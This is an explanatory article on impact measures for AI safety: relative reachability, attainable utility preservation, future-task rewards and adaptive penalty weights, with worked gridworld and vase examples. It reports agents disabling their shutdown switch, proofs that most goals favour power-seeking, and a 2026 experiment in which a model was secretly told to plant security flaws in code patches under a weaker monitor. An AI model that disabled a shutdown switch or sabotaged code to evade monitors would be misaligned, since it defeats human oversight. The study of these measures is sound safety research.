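# Impact measures based on what an agent could do, and why they miss changes in mood and goals

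## What it means to measure impact by what an agent could do

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an action matters, so that designers can penalise an artificial intelligence (AI) for needlessly large effects. Some measures count physical changes or the situations that an action makes unreachable. Others use attainable utility, which is how well an agent can achieve a given goal from its current situation. An agent here is anything that acts on goals, including a person or a program. "Can" may refer to the best result open to the agent or to the result that its actual behaviour will bring, and these differ when a person loses heart or stops wanting something.

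### Damage that the goal does not mention

Impact measures address a problem with incomplete goals. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the AI learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function that covers only the task gives no value to anything else. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on speed, the robot earns the most by walking through the vase.

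Designers can correct a reward function after they see what the AI did wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the AI optimises it, and the designers notice the mistakes and supply a better one. This works as long as the mistakes can be repaired. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place loses a few minutes. If it wrecks expensive equipment, the damage also affects later rounds, because the robot may need that equipment to optimise the corrected reward. The designers therefore need an AI that avoids drastic changes before anyone knows what the correct reward is.

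A ban on irreversible actions would be too strict. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, an AI under such a ban could never make an omelette, even if its owner wanted one. They instead subtract a penalty from the reward. At each step the AI receives r − βd, where r is the reward for the task, d is the measured impact, and β is the weight the designers give the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the time saved by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the reward for making the omelette.

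Alex Turner, first author of *Conservative Agency* and at the time a graduate student at Oregon State University, hoped impact measures could do more than keep robots from making a mess. In *Reframing Impact*, Turner (2019) suggests that a good impact measure would be the first safeguard that might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things, without assuming anything about what that objective is. The alternatives looked weaker to him. A quantilizer, an AI that picks at random among the better plans in a trusted pool, needs a pool that somebody knows to be safe. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, helps little if the AI's early actions have already left people unable to correct it.

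### A maze with four tiles

A small maze can show exactly what "attainable utility" means. A walker stands on the start tile, with a junction one step ahead. The goal tile is to the right of the junction. A dead end is to the left, and the walker can leave it only by returning to the junction.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the tile the walker occupies and where the walls are. An action is a step to a neighbouring tile. A policy π is a rule that determines what an agent does in each state. The reward function R gives 1 for arriving on the goal tile, where the walk ends, and 0 everywhere else. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 now.

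The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected return, meaning the average discounted total of reward that an agent collects if it starts in s and follows π:

V^π_R(s) = E[ R(s_0) + γR(s_1) + γ²R(s_2) + … ], with s_0 = s.

The optimal value is the highest such number that any policy achieves:

V*_R(s) = the maximum of V^π_R(s) over all policies π.

From the start tile, the best policy goes to the junction and turns right, arriving in two steps, so V* = 0.81. Now suppose the walker tosses a coin at the junction and turns the wrong way half the time. Let x be the value of standing at the junction. Half the time the walker turns right and arrives one step later, which is worth 0.9. The other half, the walker steps into the dead end and back, and faces the same coin toss two steps later, which is worth 0.81x. So x = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81x, which gives x = 0.45 / 0.595, or about 0.756.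 The start tile is one step further back, so V^π there is 0.9 × 0.756, or about 0.68.

Then a wall drops between the junction and the goal tile. No policy can reach the goal any more, so both values fall to zero. The optimal value falls by 0.81, which is the loss under the capability reading of attainable utility. The value of the coin-tosser's own policy falls by 0.68, which is the loss under the anticipation reading. For the wall, the two readings differ only in the size of the loss.

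The measure calculates loss relative to a baseline. Suppose a robot is in the maze, and a timer drops the wall after one step whatever the robot does. If the baseline is the starting state, with the maze still open, the measure counts the full loss of 0.81 against the robot, and the robot can avoid this penalty only by jamming the wall. Krakovna and colleagues produced this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. A robot with a starting-state baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, although doing so did not speed up its own task.

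If the baseline is instead the world in which the robot never acted, the wall still drops, the difference is zero, and the robot has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can give a robot a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have smashed it. In the world without the robot the vase breaks, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step, and the robot does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues, whose method penalises an AI for changing its ability to achieve goals other than its task, therefore compare acting with not acting one step at a time, so the rescue counts as a deviation only once. This "stepwise inaction" baseline also needs forecasts of an action's later effects, because a vase is still whole just after a robot sets it on a moving belt.

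### What makes something a big deal

Besides a penalty and a baseline, an impact measure needs a quantity to track. Daniel Filan (2021), who interviewed Turner for a podcast, described Turner's research as the study of AI agents through the range of goals they can achieve. Turner came to that view by asking why some events strike people as big deals. In *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner (2019) proposes that people respond to an event by asking themselves, "How does this change my ability to get what I want?", and that the answer is the impact.

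One reader found this close to a tautology. Turner agreed that it was one but thought it worth saying, because almost everyone who had written about impact had started with vases and other objects, without acknowledging that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want.

On Turner's account, people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. This is a tautology, but it still excludes a fair amount. When a passenger announces an address, a taxi driver's plans change completely, but if one address is as good as another, the driver is no better or worse off. The reader who raised this case thought it was an obvious impact, while Turner thought the driver had merely learned something. Because the account depends on beliefs, a walker in the maze who does not understand the rules can watch the wall drop and feel no impact. Another reader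 imagined a long-dead alien planet, beyond anyone's help, whose joys and sufferings had exactly cancelled out, and felt that news of its destruction would still be momentous. Turner did not feel this at all. He had tried the opening posts on about twenty people and found that the intuitions carried over, but he acknowledged that minds differ.

An event can matter greatly to one agent and not at all to another, because agents have different goals. Turner illustrates this with Pebblehoarders, robots that value only collections of pebbles. If all the pebbles on their planet turned to obsidian, they would lose everything they care about, but a human would hardly notice. The torture of humans on a distant planet would horrify humans but not Pebblehoarders. An asteroid striking Earth would ruin the plans of everyone there, including any Pebblehoarders, because they couldn't collect pebbles after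 being destroyed. Turner uses "value impact" for effects that matter only to agents with particular goals and "objective impact" for effects that matter to agents with almost any goal. Plainer names are "goal-specific" and "general". In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah describes general harms as those that reduce one's ability to pursue nearly any goal. A general effect need not reach everyone. For example, if a stranger finds a hundred dollars, the money helps the stranger, whatever the stranger wants, but does nothing for anyone else.

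Both kinds of impact occur in the maze. A second agent, whose goal is to reach the dead end, also has an optimal value of 0.81 from the start tile. The wall beside the goal tile doesn't change that value, so the wall's impact is goal-specific. If the wall is instead just in front of the start tile, both agents' values drop from 0.81 to zero. Only an agent whose goal was to stay where it started would be unaffected. It is easy to invent cases in between, such as a gift voucher that only one person can use and only one shop accepts. Turner declined to draw an exact line, arguing that natural events tend to matter either to very few kinds of agent or to nearly all of them.

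Designers who do not know the right goal can still use an impact measure because it covers general impact. In an example from Turner and colleagues, paint spilled in the factory interferes with every objective that involves a clean floor, and the correct objective may well be one of them.

Impact also depends on a person's situation and expectations. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, gives the example of a traffic jam, which is a disaster for a late commuter but doesn't matter to anyone else. Turner also imagines people who grew up expecting the sun to explode as a supernova. Learning that it would not explode would be tremendous news to them, but the sun's survival has no impact on us because we already expect it. Similarly, a wall in the maze that the walker has always known about takes nothing away, but its unexpected removal adds 0.81. One reader doubted the psychology, remarking that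 when a predicted doomsday passes, the believers are more likely to be at a loss than to feel richer. That may be true of doomsday cults, but an unchanged fact can still count as a gain, a loss or nothing depending on what it is compared with.

### The case against measuring change in the world

The obvious alternative is to measure how much the world itself has changed. Turner held a version of this view in 2018, when he tied impact to changes in the identities of objects, but he argued against it a year later in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, written under his forum name (TurnTrout, 2019). He asks the reader to imagine someone who has no idea what anything is made of but gets through the day well enough, and then receives a $20,000 bonus. Turner predicts that the bonus would feel exactly as big a deal to this person as to someone who knows about molecules.

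The bonus example is half of an argument that people do not judge impact from the details of the world's state. If they did, their judgement would either depend on their ontology, meaning their inventory of what the world consists of, or not. If it depended on their ontology, the bonus should feel different to the person ignorant of physics. If it did not, feelings of impact should stay steady when someone's ontology collapses, as when a physics student concludes that only particles exist and that love therefore cannot. Turner had been through such a crisis and remembered being unsure at the time what was a big deal. His theory accounts for this, because a person in that condition does not know whether anything is worth attaining.

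This evidence is thin, since it consists of one prediction about a feeling and one memory. The example of the stars is a better argument. Suppose something scrambles a mass of stars that nobody will ever be able to reach. The physical change is enormous, but it doesn't affect what anyone can do. A measure of physical change would have to rank it above a death in the family.

Ricardo Meneghin, commenting on the post, rejected the example, arguing that no useful agent compares complete descriptions of the universe. Meneghin said an agent uses an internal model that already ignores the air it displaces and gives weight to what matters, so comparing states within that model would give a sensible measure without further work. But the model's weights depend on what the agent is trying to do. If the agent has the wrong goal, its model may leave out the vase.

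Some measures fall between the two views. Krakovna and colleagues score an action by how much harder it makes reaching each possible state, averaged over all states. By their formula, the reachability of the goal tile from the start of the maze is the discount factor raised to the number of steps on the best route, which is again 0.81. Under certain conditions, their measure is a special case of attainable utility, with one goal for each state and all goals weighted equally. Some refinements account for people caring about some states more than others, and Turner describes these as his own theory with extra steps.

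State-based measures have one practical advantage, which the commenter riceissa raised with Turner. A program can compare two states without understanding people, but to calculate an action's impact on humans in Turner's sense, it would have to learn what humans want, which many had hoped to avoid. Matthew Barnett replied that an error in the goals used for a penalty is probably less dangerous than the same error in a goal that the AI maximises. Turner replied that the theory describes why people find things impactful and that he had not yet addressed what anyone should build.

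In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Filan objected to starting with an analysis of the English word "impact". He thought that to design a low-impact AI, one should begin with situations in which a system might behave dangerously and look for what they have in common. Turner replied that the order was mostly a matter of exposition. The intuitions had turned out to be clear-cut, he said, and had led to what people want from such an AI: it should have no incentive to catastrophically reduce their attainable utility, and it should still carry out decent plans. If the intuitions had been misleading, he would have used test cases instead. He added that people who argue from test cases before agreeing on what they want tend to mix up different concerns. His defence depends on the intuitions being clear-cut, and the readers who disagreed about the taxi and the dead planet give some reason to doubt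 that they are. Filan's advice seems safer for anyone who wants to turn the intuition into a formula, because a phrase that everyone accepts can still be formalised in more than one way.

"Ability to get what I want" is ambiguous, because "ability" could mean the best one could do or what one will do. When Turner listed ways in which his old rule about objects had gone wrong, he included a broken heart and a pill that makes murder seem acceptable. Both are very big deals. But someone with a broken heart may have the same health, money and free hours as before, and the best that this person could do may not have changed. Suppose the walker in the open maze becomes dispirited and takes the wrong turning nine times out of ten. The value of the policy the walker follows, V^π, drops from 0.68 to 0.30, while the value of the best policy, V*, stays at 0.81 because the best route is still open. Turner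 and colleagues define attainable utility as V*. Yet when a reader of *Attainable Utility Theory* asked what "want" meant, Turner described a worry about V^π. He imagined losing the part of his mind that motivates him, and was troubled that his future actions would probably no longer push the world towards outcomes he prefers.

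## A robot and a vase

A robot has to cross a room. The short route goes through a narrow gap beside a vase, which the robot can't avoid knocking over. The detour is slower but leaves the vase standing. The task reward is 1.0 for the short route and 0.8 for the detour. It doesn't account for the vase, so a robot with no penalty takes the short route and breaks the vase.

Researchers have proposed three related ways to change this outcome: relative reachability, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and a reward for possible future tasks. Each scores an action by what the robot could still achieve afterwards if it did its best. They differ in what they count as an achievement and which baseline they use.

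### Relative reachability

Relative reachability is the measure by which Krakovna and colleagues average how much harder an action makes it to reach each state. Write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x, which is 0 if no route leads there. If s is the state after the robot acts and s′ is the baseline state, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ_y max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 ),

where the sum runs over all N states y. Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses count.

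Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes twenty states, and discounting is slight enough to ignore. At first the robot can reach all twenty states, because it can always break the vase later. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only ten. Reachability has dropped from 1 to 0 for half the states, so the penalty is 0.5. The detour incurs no penalty and earns 0.8. If the penalty has weight β, the short route earns 1.0 − 0.5β, so the robot takes the detour when β exceeds 0.4.

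Earlier methods checked only whether the robot could return to the baseline state, so any irreversible action incurred the maximum penalty, however small the damage. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small grid where a box blocks the robot's way. The robot can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or push it sideways and take a slightly longer path. Both moves are irreversible because the robot ends up on the other side of the box. Under the older penalty, the robot always pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability led it to push the box sideways, which leaves many more states within reach.

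Because the penalty is an average over states, each additional broken vase adds less to it than the one before. With two vases in the room, breaking one puts half the states out of reach and breaking both puts three quarters out of reach. With three vases, breaking all of them puts seven eighths out of reach. Even with a hundred vases, smashing all of them incurs less than twice the penalty for smashing one, so the penalty does little to deter a robot that has already broken a few from breaking more.

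### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replaced the list of states with a list of goals. In AUP the designers supply auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and the AI estimates how well it could achieve each of them. Q_i(s, a) is the value, for auxiliary goal i, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally for that goal from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define

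Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

R is the task reward, and λ (zero or greater) sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is divided by the scale because the units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary. If the designers double every auxiliary reward, the penalty and the scale both double, so the robot's behaviour stays the same.

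Give the robot three auxiliary goals, with invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after breaking the vase | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers in the vase | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Wash the windows | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Carry boxes through the gap | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | | 9 |

The scaled penalty for breaking the vase is 9/20, or 0.45. Assume for simplicity that the detour changes none of the three values. With λ = 2, the short route gives 1.0 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1, which is less than the detour's 0.8, so the robot goes around. With λ = 0.2, the short route gives 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.91, so the robot breaks the vase. The robot's choice switches at a λ of about 0.44, where the penalty of 0.45λ equals the 0.2 of reward lost by taking the detour.

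The third goal adds to the penalty even though the robot has become better at it. Turner and colleagues count gains so that the penalty discourages the robot from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead the designers to switch the robot off, then hiding from them increases its ability to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

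Even with gains included, comparing an action with a single idle step can give far too small a penalty. Suppose the designers will switch the robot off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If it disables the switch now, the auxiliary value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 with γ = 0.996. If it waits a step, it can still disable the switch on the next one, so the value is 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the real alternative to disabling the switch is shutdown, which has a value of 0. This happens because the value of waiting depends on what the robot could do. It is calculated as if the robot will go on to do whatever is best for the auxiliary goal, even if it would in fact keep waiting. Turner and colleagues correct for this by having the robot use a model of the environment to forecast several idle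 steps after each option. It then compares the auxiliary values at the end, when the robot is running in one branch and switched off in the other.

### A reward for future tasks

The third measure pays the robot for staying capable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason to care about side effects: the robot may have another job to do in the same room, and nobody will reset the room first. Let F(i) be the probability that the next job is task i, and let V*_i(s) be the best the robot could do at it from state s. After T steps, the robot receives an extra reward of

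r_aux(s_T) = β × D(s_T) × Σ_i F(i) V*_i(s_T).

The factor D is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. Here γ serves as the chance that the current task continues for another step, so 1 − γ is the chance that the next task starts now. In the experiments, each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target.

In the vase room, if we again ignore discounting, a robot that takes the short route finishes with ten of the twenty possible targets still available and collects 1.0 + 0.5β. If it takes the detour, all twenty are still available and it collects 0.8 + β. The detour earns more when β exceeds 0.4, the same threshold as under relative reachability.

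On its own, this reward encourages interference. In a world with two states, the first might normally change into the second with no way back. A robot that blocks the change keeps both states available. Krakovna and colleagues show that the robot gains by blocking unless the second state is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the first to be the target. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 100.

They remove the incentive with an imaginary reference agent. It follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the task for as many steps as the robot has taken. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the robot gets the extra reward only when both reach the target. If nothing in the environment depends on chance, the extra reward for each task is the smaller of the two agents' optimal values. The robot therefore gets no extra reward for keeping a task available that would have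 become impossible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such environments no policy gets more of the extra reward than the default policy, and that the incentives match those of relative reachability.

The proof doesn't carry over to a world with random events. In one example, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The robot should leave the person alone in that one case and avoid breaking the vase in the other nine, so it needs to know whether the person would have broken the vase this time. A simulator can replay the same random events, but it is unclear how anyone would do this outside a simulator.

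AUP compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Krakovna and colleagues used the world without the robot's actions as the baseline in the first version of relative reachability, then adopted a stepwise baseline in a later revision. For their future-task method, they returned to a default that runs from the beginning, and they explain why with an example. A robot has to leave a house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty when it opens the door because the vase is forecast to break, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the robot is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it gains nothing by closing the door. If the robot is instead compared with one that never left the house, where the vase stays intact, closing the door helps it avoid a penalty.

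With a default that runs from the start, the robot again rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. Krakovna and colleagues would fix this through the task reward, by rewarding the robot in every state in which the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. They argue that undoing an effect can be good or bad depending on whether the effect was part of the task, and that the task reward should cover the task. This seems fair for a vase, but it gives some of the work back to the designers. No choice of starting point helps if doing nothing is itself dangerous. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats would not count as a loss when compared with that default.

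In the 2020 experiments, an exact version of the future-tasks reward with the reference agent produced no side effects and no interference in the four environments small enough for it to run. Without the reference agent, the robot took a customer's sushi off the belt in every episode. A neural network that estimated the same values was less reliable. It interfered with the sushi an average of 0.05 times per episode with the reference agent and 0.64 times without it. In the largest puzzle, where the exact method ran out of memory, the network caused about one side effect per episode, while a robot with no extra reward caused three.

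### AUP in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid environments. In "Options", the robot can wedge a crate into a corner on its way to the goal. In "Damage", a person paces across the robot's path. In "Correction", the robot will be switched off within two steps unless it disables a switch. "Offset" has the vase on the belt, and in "Interference", the robot can stop a pallet that is on its way to a person. Finishing the task earned 1 point, and causing the side effect subtracted 2, in a score that the robot never received.

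The robot had thirty auxiliary goals, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. It learned their values over 6,000 episodes, moving entirely at random for the first 4,000. The main version of AUP then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, with λ = 0.67. The experiment compared it with a standard learner without a penalty, relative reachability with its original baseline, and versions of AUP that each changed one design choice.

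| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, baseline of never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
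| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The failures match the theory. The version without a model compared single steps, so it disabled the switch. To pass "Correction", the robot must let itself be shut down with the task unfinished, since it cannot reach the goal in time without disabling the switch. AUP stopped the pallet when its baseline was the starting state. A robot that compared itself with never having acted put the vase back on the belt.

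Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. If they are right, AUP did better in these tests because of those two choices, and the move from states to goals made no difference. That move may matter more in larger environments, because relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, while AUP requires values only for the goals on its list. Krakovna and colleagues found in similar comparisons in their revised paper that both measures performed well with the stepwise baseline on their sushi, vase and box tests.

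The robot never finished when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the robot can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the scale, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. In the invented example, λ = 2 was harmless only because the robot could still achieve its other goals after crossing the room. A value of λ that works in one environment can therefore keep a robot from finishing its task in another.

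### SafeLife

These grids had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) presented a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* and wrote that AUP would need further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Their benchmark builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell in a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and creates or destroys cells. Some existing patterns are green and fragile, and the task reward ignores them.

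Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) addressed this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. In an environment with billions of states, no agent could learn the value of a goal that assigns an unrelated random number to each state. They instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress its observations into a single number. Maximising that number was the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could do this, and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

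The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had never interfered. The main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO's | AUP's reward relative to PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
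| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state did better than AUP on side effects in some of the static environments, though it generally earned less reward. Where yellow cells appeared at random, the grid kept changing regardless of what the agent did, so the agent under this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

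AUP has an advantage over such a penalty when changes are easy to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from each of two states to the other within k steps, their values differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.996 and k = 2, the difference is at most about 2, where the maximum possible value is 250. AUP therefore gives only a small penalty for moving a crate and moving it back, but it can give a large one for wedging the crate in a corner.

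The agents were tested only in the environments in which they had trained, and AUP's performance varied with the random set of environments. When λ was well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although more goals had made the penalty more informative in the small grids, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Still, AUP reduced side effects in a much larger environment than those grids without any description of what to protect.

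### How heavy the penalty should be

Neither set of experiments provides a rule for choosing λ in advance. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) recommends starting with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing and lowering it slowly until the AI does something useful. A plan with more utility and more impact becomes the better choice once 1/λ exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. For the vase, that ratio is 0.45/0.2, or 2.25, which gives the same λ of 0.44 as before.

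Slow relaxation is safe only if useful plans come well before catastrophic ones. TurnTrout proves a condition under which they do. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. Then the AI will already have chosen a reasonable plan by some value of 1/λ, and it can't choose a catastrophe until 1/λ is three times that value. TurnTrout acknowledges that the factor of ten is an informal judgement. The guarantee also covers only the ratio between these two values of 1/λ, so a team that arbitrarily starts at λ = 1 may already be past the point where the AI could choose a catastrophe. TurnTrout suggests a starting allowance as small as the impact of making one paperclip.

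Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let λ change while the AI is in use. After each decision someone reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the system sets

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the rate of harm that the operators will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustment. Harm makes the penalty heavier and safe decisions make it lighter.

Suppose the robot follows such a rule and crosses a new room with a new vase every day. The scaled penalty is 0.45, α = 0.1, η = 0.3 and λ starts at 0.2. On the first day the robot breaks the vase, and λ rises by 0.27 to 0.47. On the second day it goes around, and λ falls by 0.03 to 0.44, just under the threshold, so on the third day it breaks another. This raises λ to 0.71, and it takes nine safe days to fall back to 0.44. From then on the robot breaks exactly one vase in ten. Overman and Bayati prove that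 the long-run average loss will not exceed α, even in an environment that changes or works against the system. They also say that a method that controls an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

They also drop the auxiliary goals and allow any score from any "overseer" in place of each Q_i, such as a weaker AI model's rating of how suspicious an action appears. The penalty is still the sum of absolute differences from a cautious baseline action, but most of the scores no longer measure ability. The main experiments therefore test the form of AUP's penalty, not the idea that changes in ability reveal harm.

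In the largest experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. For about half the problems, Overman and Bayati secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch in ten calls after reading it alongside four random files from the project. Without the penalty, the system chose a sabotaged patch 55% of the time and solved 29% of the problems. With the penalty set to tolerate a 5% sabotage rate, it chose sabotaged patches 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3%. Always taking the least thorough patch, which was never sabotaged, solved 12%. The penalty held sabotage to the tolerated rate but lost most of the gain in solved problems that the stronger patches provided.

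In text adventures with moral choices, five overseers rated actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, setting the tolerated rate at 10% reduced violations from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

A smaller experiment compares the method directly with AUP at a fixed λ, and there the overseers do use the values of auxiliary goals. An agent crosses a grid full of animals that are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The two methods were set to cause harm on about the same share of steps (22.5% for AUP and 22.9% for the adjustable version), and the adjustable version earned a reward of 70 against AUP's 62. Its rate of harm also varied much less between runs. In a pair of sample journeys, it harmed fewer animals than AUP in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19). The totals are close, so the gain comes mainly from when the agent takes its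 risks.

The proof requires the penalty to be above zero for harmful actions. Overman and Bayati show that the smaller the difference between the overseers' scores for a harmful action and the baseline, the larger λ has to be. If there is no difference, no λ is large enough, because the penalty stays at zero. AUP likewise cannot penalize a harm that leaves every auxiliary value unchanged, however heavily the penalty is weighted.

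### Where the auxiliary goals come from

One objection to AUP is that its list of auxiliary goals implicitly depends on human values. Flower arranging was on the robot's list because somebody knew that people like vases. If designers need to know what people care about to choose the auxiliary goals, they could put that knowledge into the task reward and drop the penalty.

Random goals often sufficed. In the "Options" grid, Turner and colleagues needed only five. The vase room suggests why so few can be enough. Suppose each random goal assigns an independent number to each of the twenty states, and a robot pursuing that goal would settle in the state with the highest number. Half the time that state has a whole vase, in which case breaking the vase reduces the goal's value. The chance that breaking it affects none of five such goals is 1 in 32. Goals unrelated to vases still depend on which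 states are available, as does the correct goal that the designers failed to write down.

The reply works for detecting a loss, but random goals don't show how much people mind it. If the vase were a cracked cup that its owner means to throw away, the states, the random goals and the average penalty would all be the same. A cautious designer may accept that, since an AI that spares worthless cups does little harm. But the designer will have to lower λ until the AI does its job, and that reduces the penalty for every loss, including the ones that matter.

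Researchers who wanted impact measures to distinguish better between effects have returned to human judgement. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight and learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and then keeps those skills as auxiliary goals while pursuing something more ambitious. In the 2026 experiments, the overseers rated honesty and fairness, and adjusting λ required someone to say after each action whether it had done harm. Random goals remain the better option where nobody can supply such judgements, although the evidence for them comes from grid-based environments.

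### Penalising gains in power

The designers of a very capable AI may worry less about vases than about the AI taking control. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Most goals would then give an AI a reason to gain power.

Turner had already proposed a version of AUP for this problem in 2020, in a post called *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman*. It replaces the list of auxiliary rewards with the AI's own task reward, and penalises the AI only for becoming better able to earn that reward. An AI that seeks power does so to achieve its goal, so a gain in power should appear as a gain in this ability. The designers also no longer have to choose auxiliary rewards.

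In the maze from the previous section, stepping from the start tile towards the goal is worth 0.81 to the walker, and waiting for one step is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729. Ordinary progress therefore counts as a gain of 0.081. Suppose someone will switch the walker off unless it spends this step disabling the switch. Waiting is then worth nothing and disabling the switch is worth 0.729, so the gain is nine times as large. A suitable λ could allow ordinary progress and deter disabling the switch.

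This version no longer protects the vase. Breaking it doesn't make the robot better at crossing rooms in future, so the penalty applies only to the progress the robot makes by taking the short route. This version also relies on one number to represent power, and an AI's own measured ability can stay constant while other systems act for it. Turner writes in his dissertation that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

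### Whose ability the penalty measures

All of these penalties track what the AI can do, although Turner's account of impact began with people and their ability to get what they want. The AI's abilities matter here because AUP is meant to keep the AI able to do well once its designers have corrected its reward function. People benefit indirectly, because the corrected AI will work for them.

Another, practical reason is that an AI can learn its own Q-values by trying things and recording the rewards. To estimate a person's ability, it would need to know what the person wants and can do. Turner and colleagues, describing their SafeLife agent, say they neither assume nor model the presence of another agent.

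The two kinds of ability often change together. A broken machine is a loss to both the factory robot and the factory's owner. Even the person in the "Damage" grid gets some protection, but only as an object in the environment. When the robot bumps into the person, the person disappears from the grid, and states that contained a person are no longer available to the robot's random goals. A crate in the same place would get the same protection. If an action changes only a person's mood, and the robot can still reach everything its auxiliary goals require, the penalty is zero.

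A designer could try to close this gap by putting the person's goals on the list and tracking how well the person, instead of the robot, could achieve them. The formula would stay the same, but each Q_i would stand for the best result the person could achieve.

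## A sad person who could work but will not

Adding a person's goals to the AI's list would still leave changes of mood out of the penalty. Turner himself gave an example in *The Gears of Impact* (October 2019), which describes someone who is sad and has work to do. The work doesn't feel physically impossible, so the person still feels that they "could" do plenty of it. Then the sadness suddenly lifts. The change feels like a big deal, but comparing what the person could do before and after shows no difference. Turner concluded that people must judge impact by something other than what they could do.

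### One evening in numbers

Turner gives the sad person three ways to spend the time, each with a probability and a value in arbitrary units. The last column adds invented probabilities for the same person in a cheerful mood.

| Option | Value | Probability when sad | Probability when cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mope and watch Netflix | 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Text an ex | −500 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Work | 10 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

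The best option is work, worth 10, in either mood. The expected result for the sad person is

0.90 × 1 + 0.06 × (−500) + 0.04 × 10 = 0.9 − 30 + 0.4 = −28.7.

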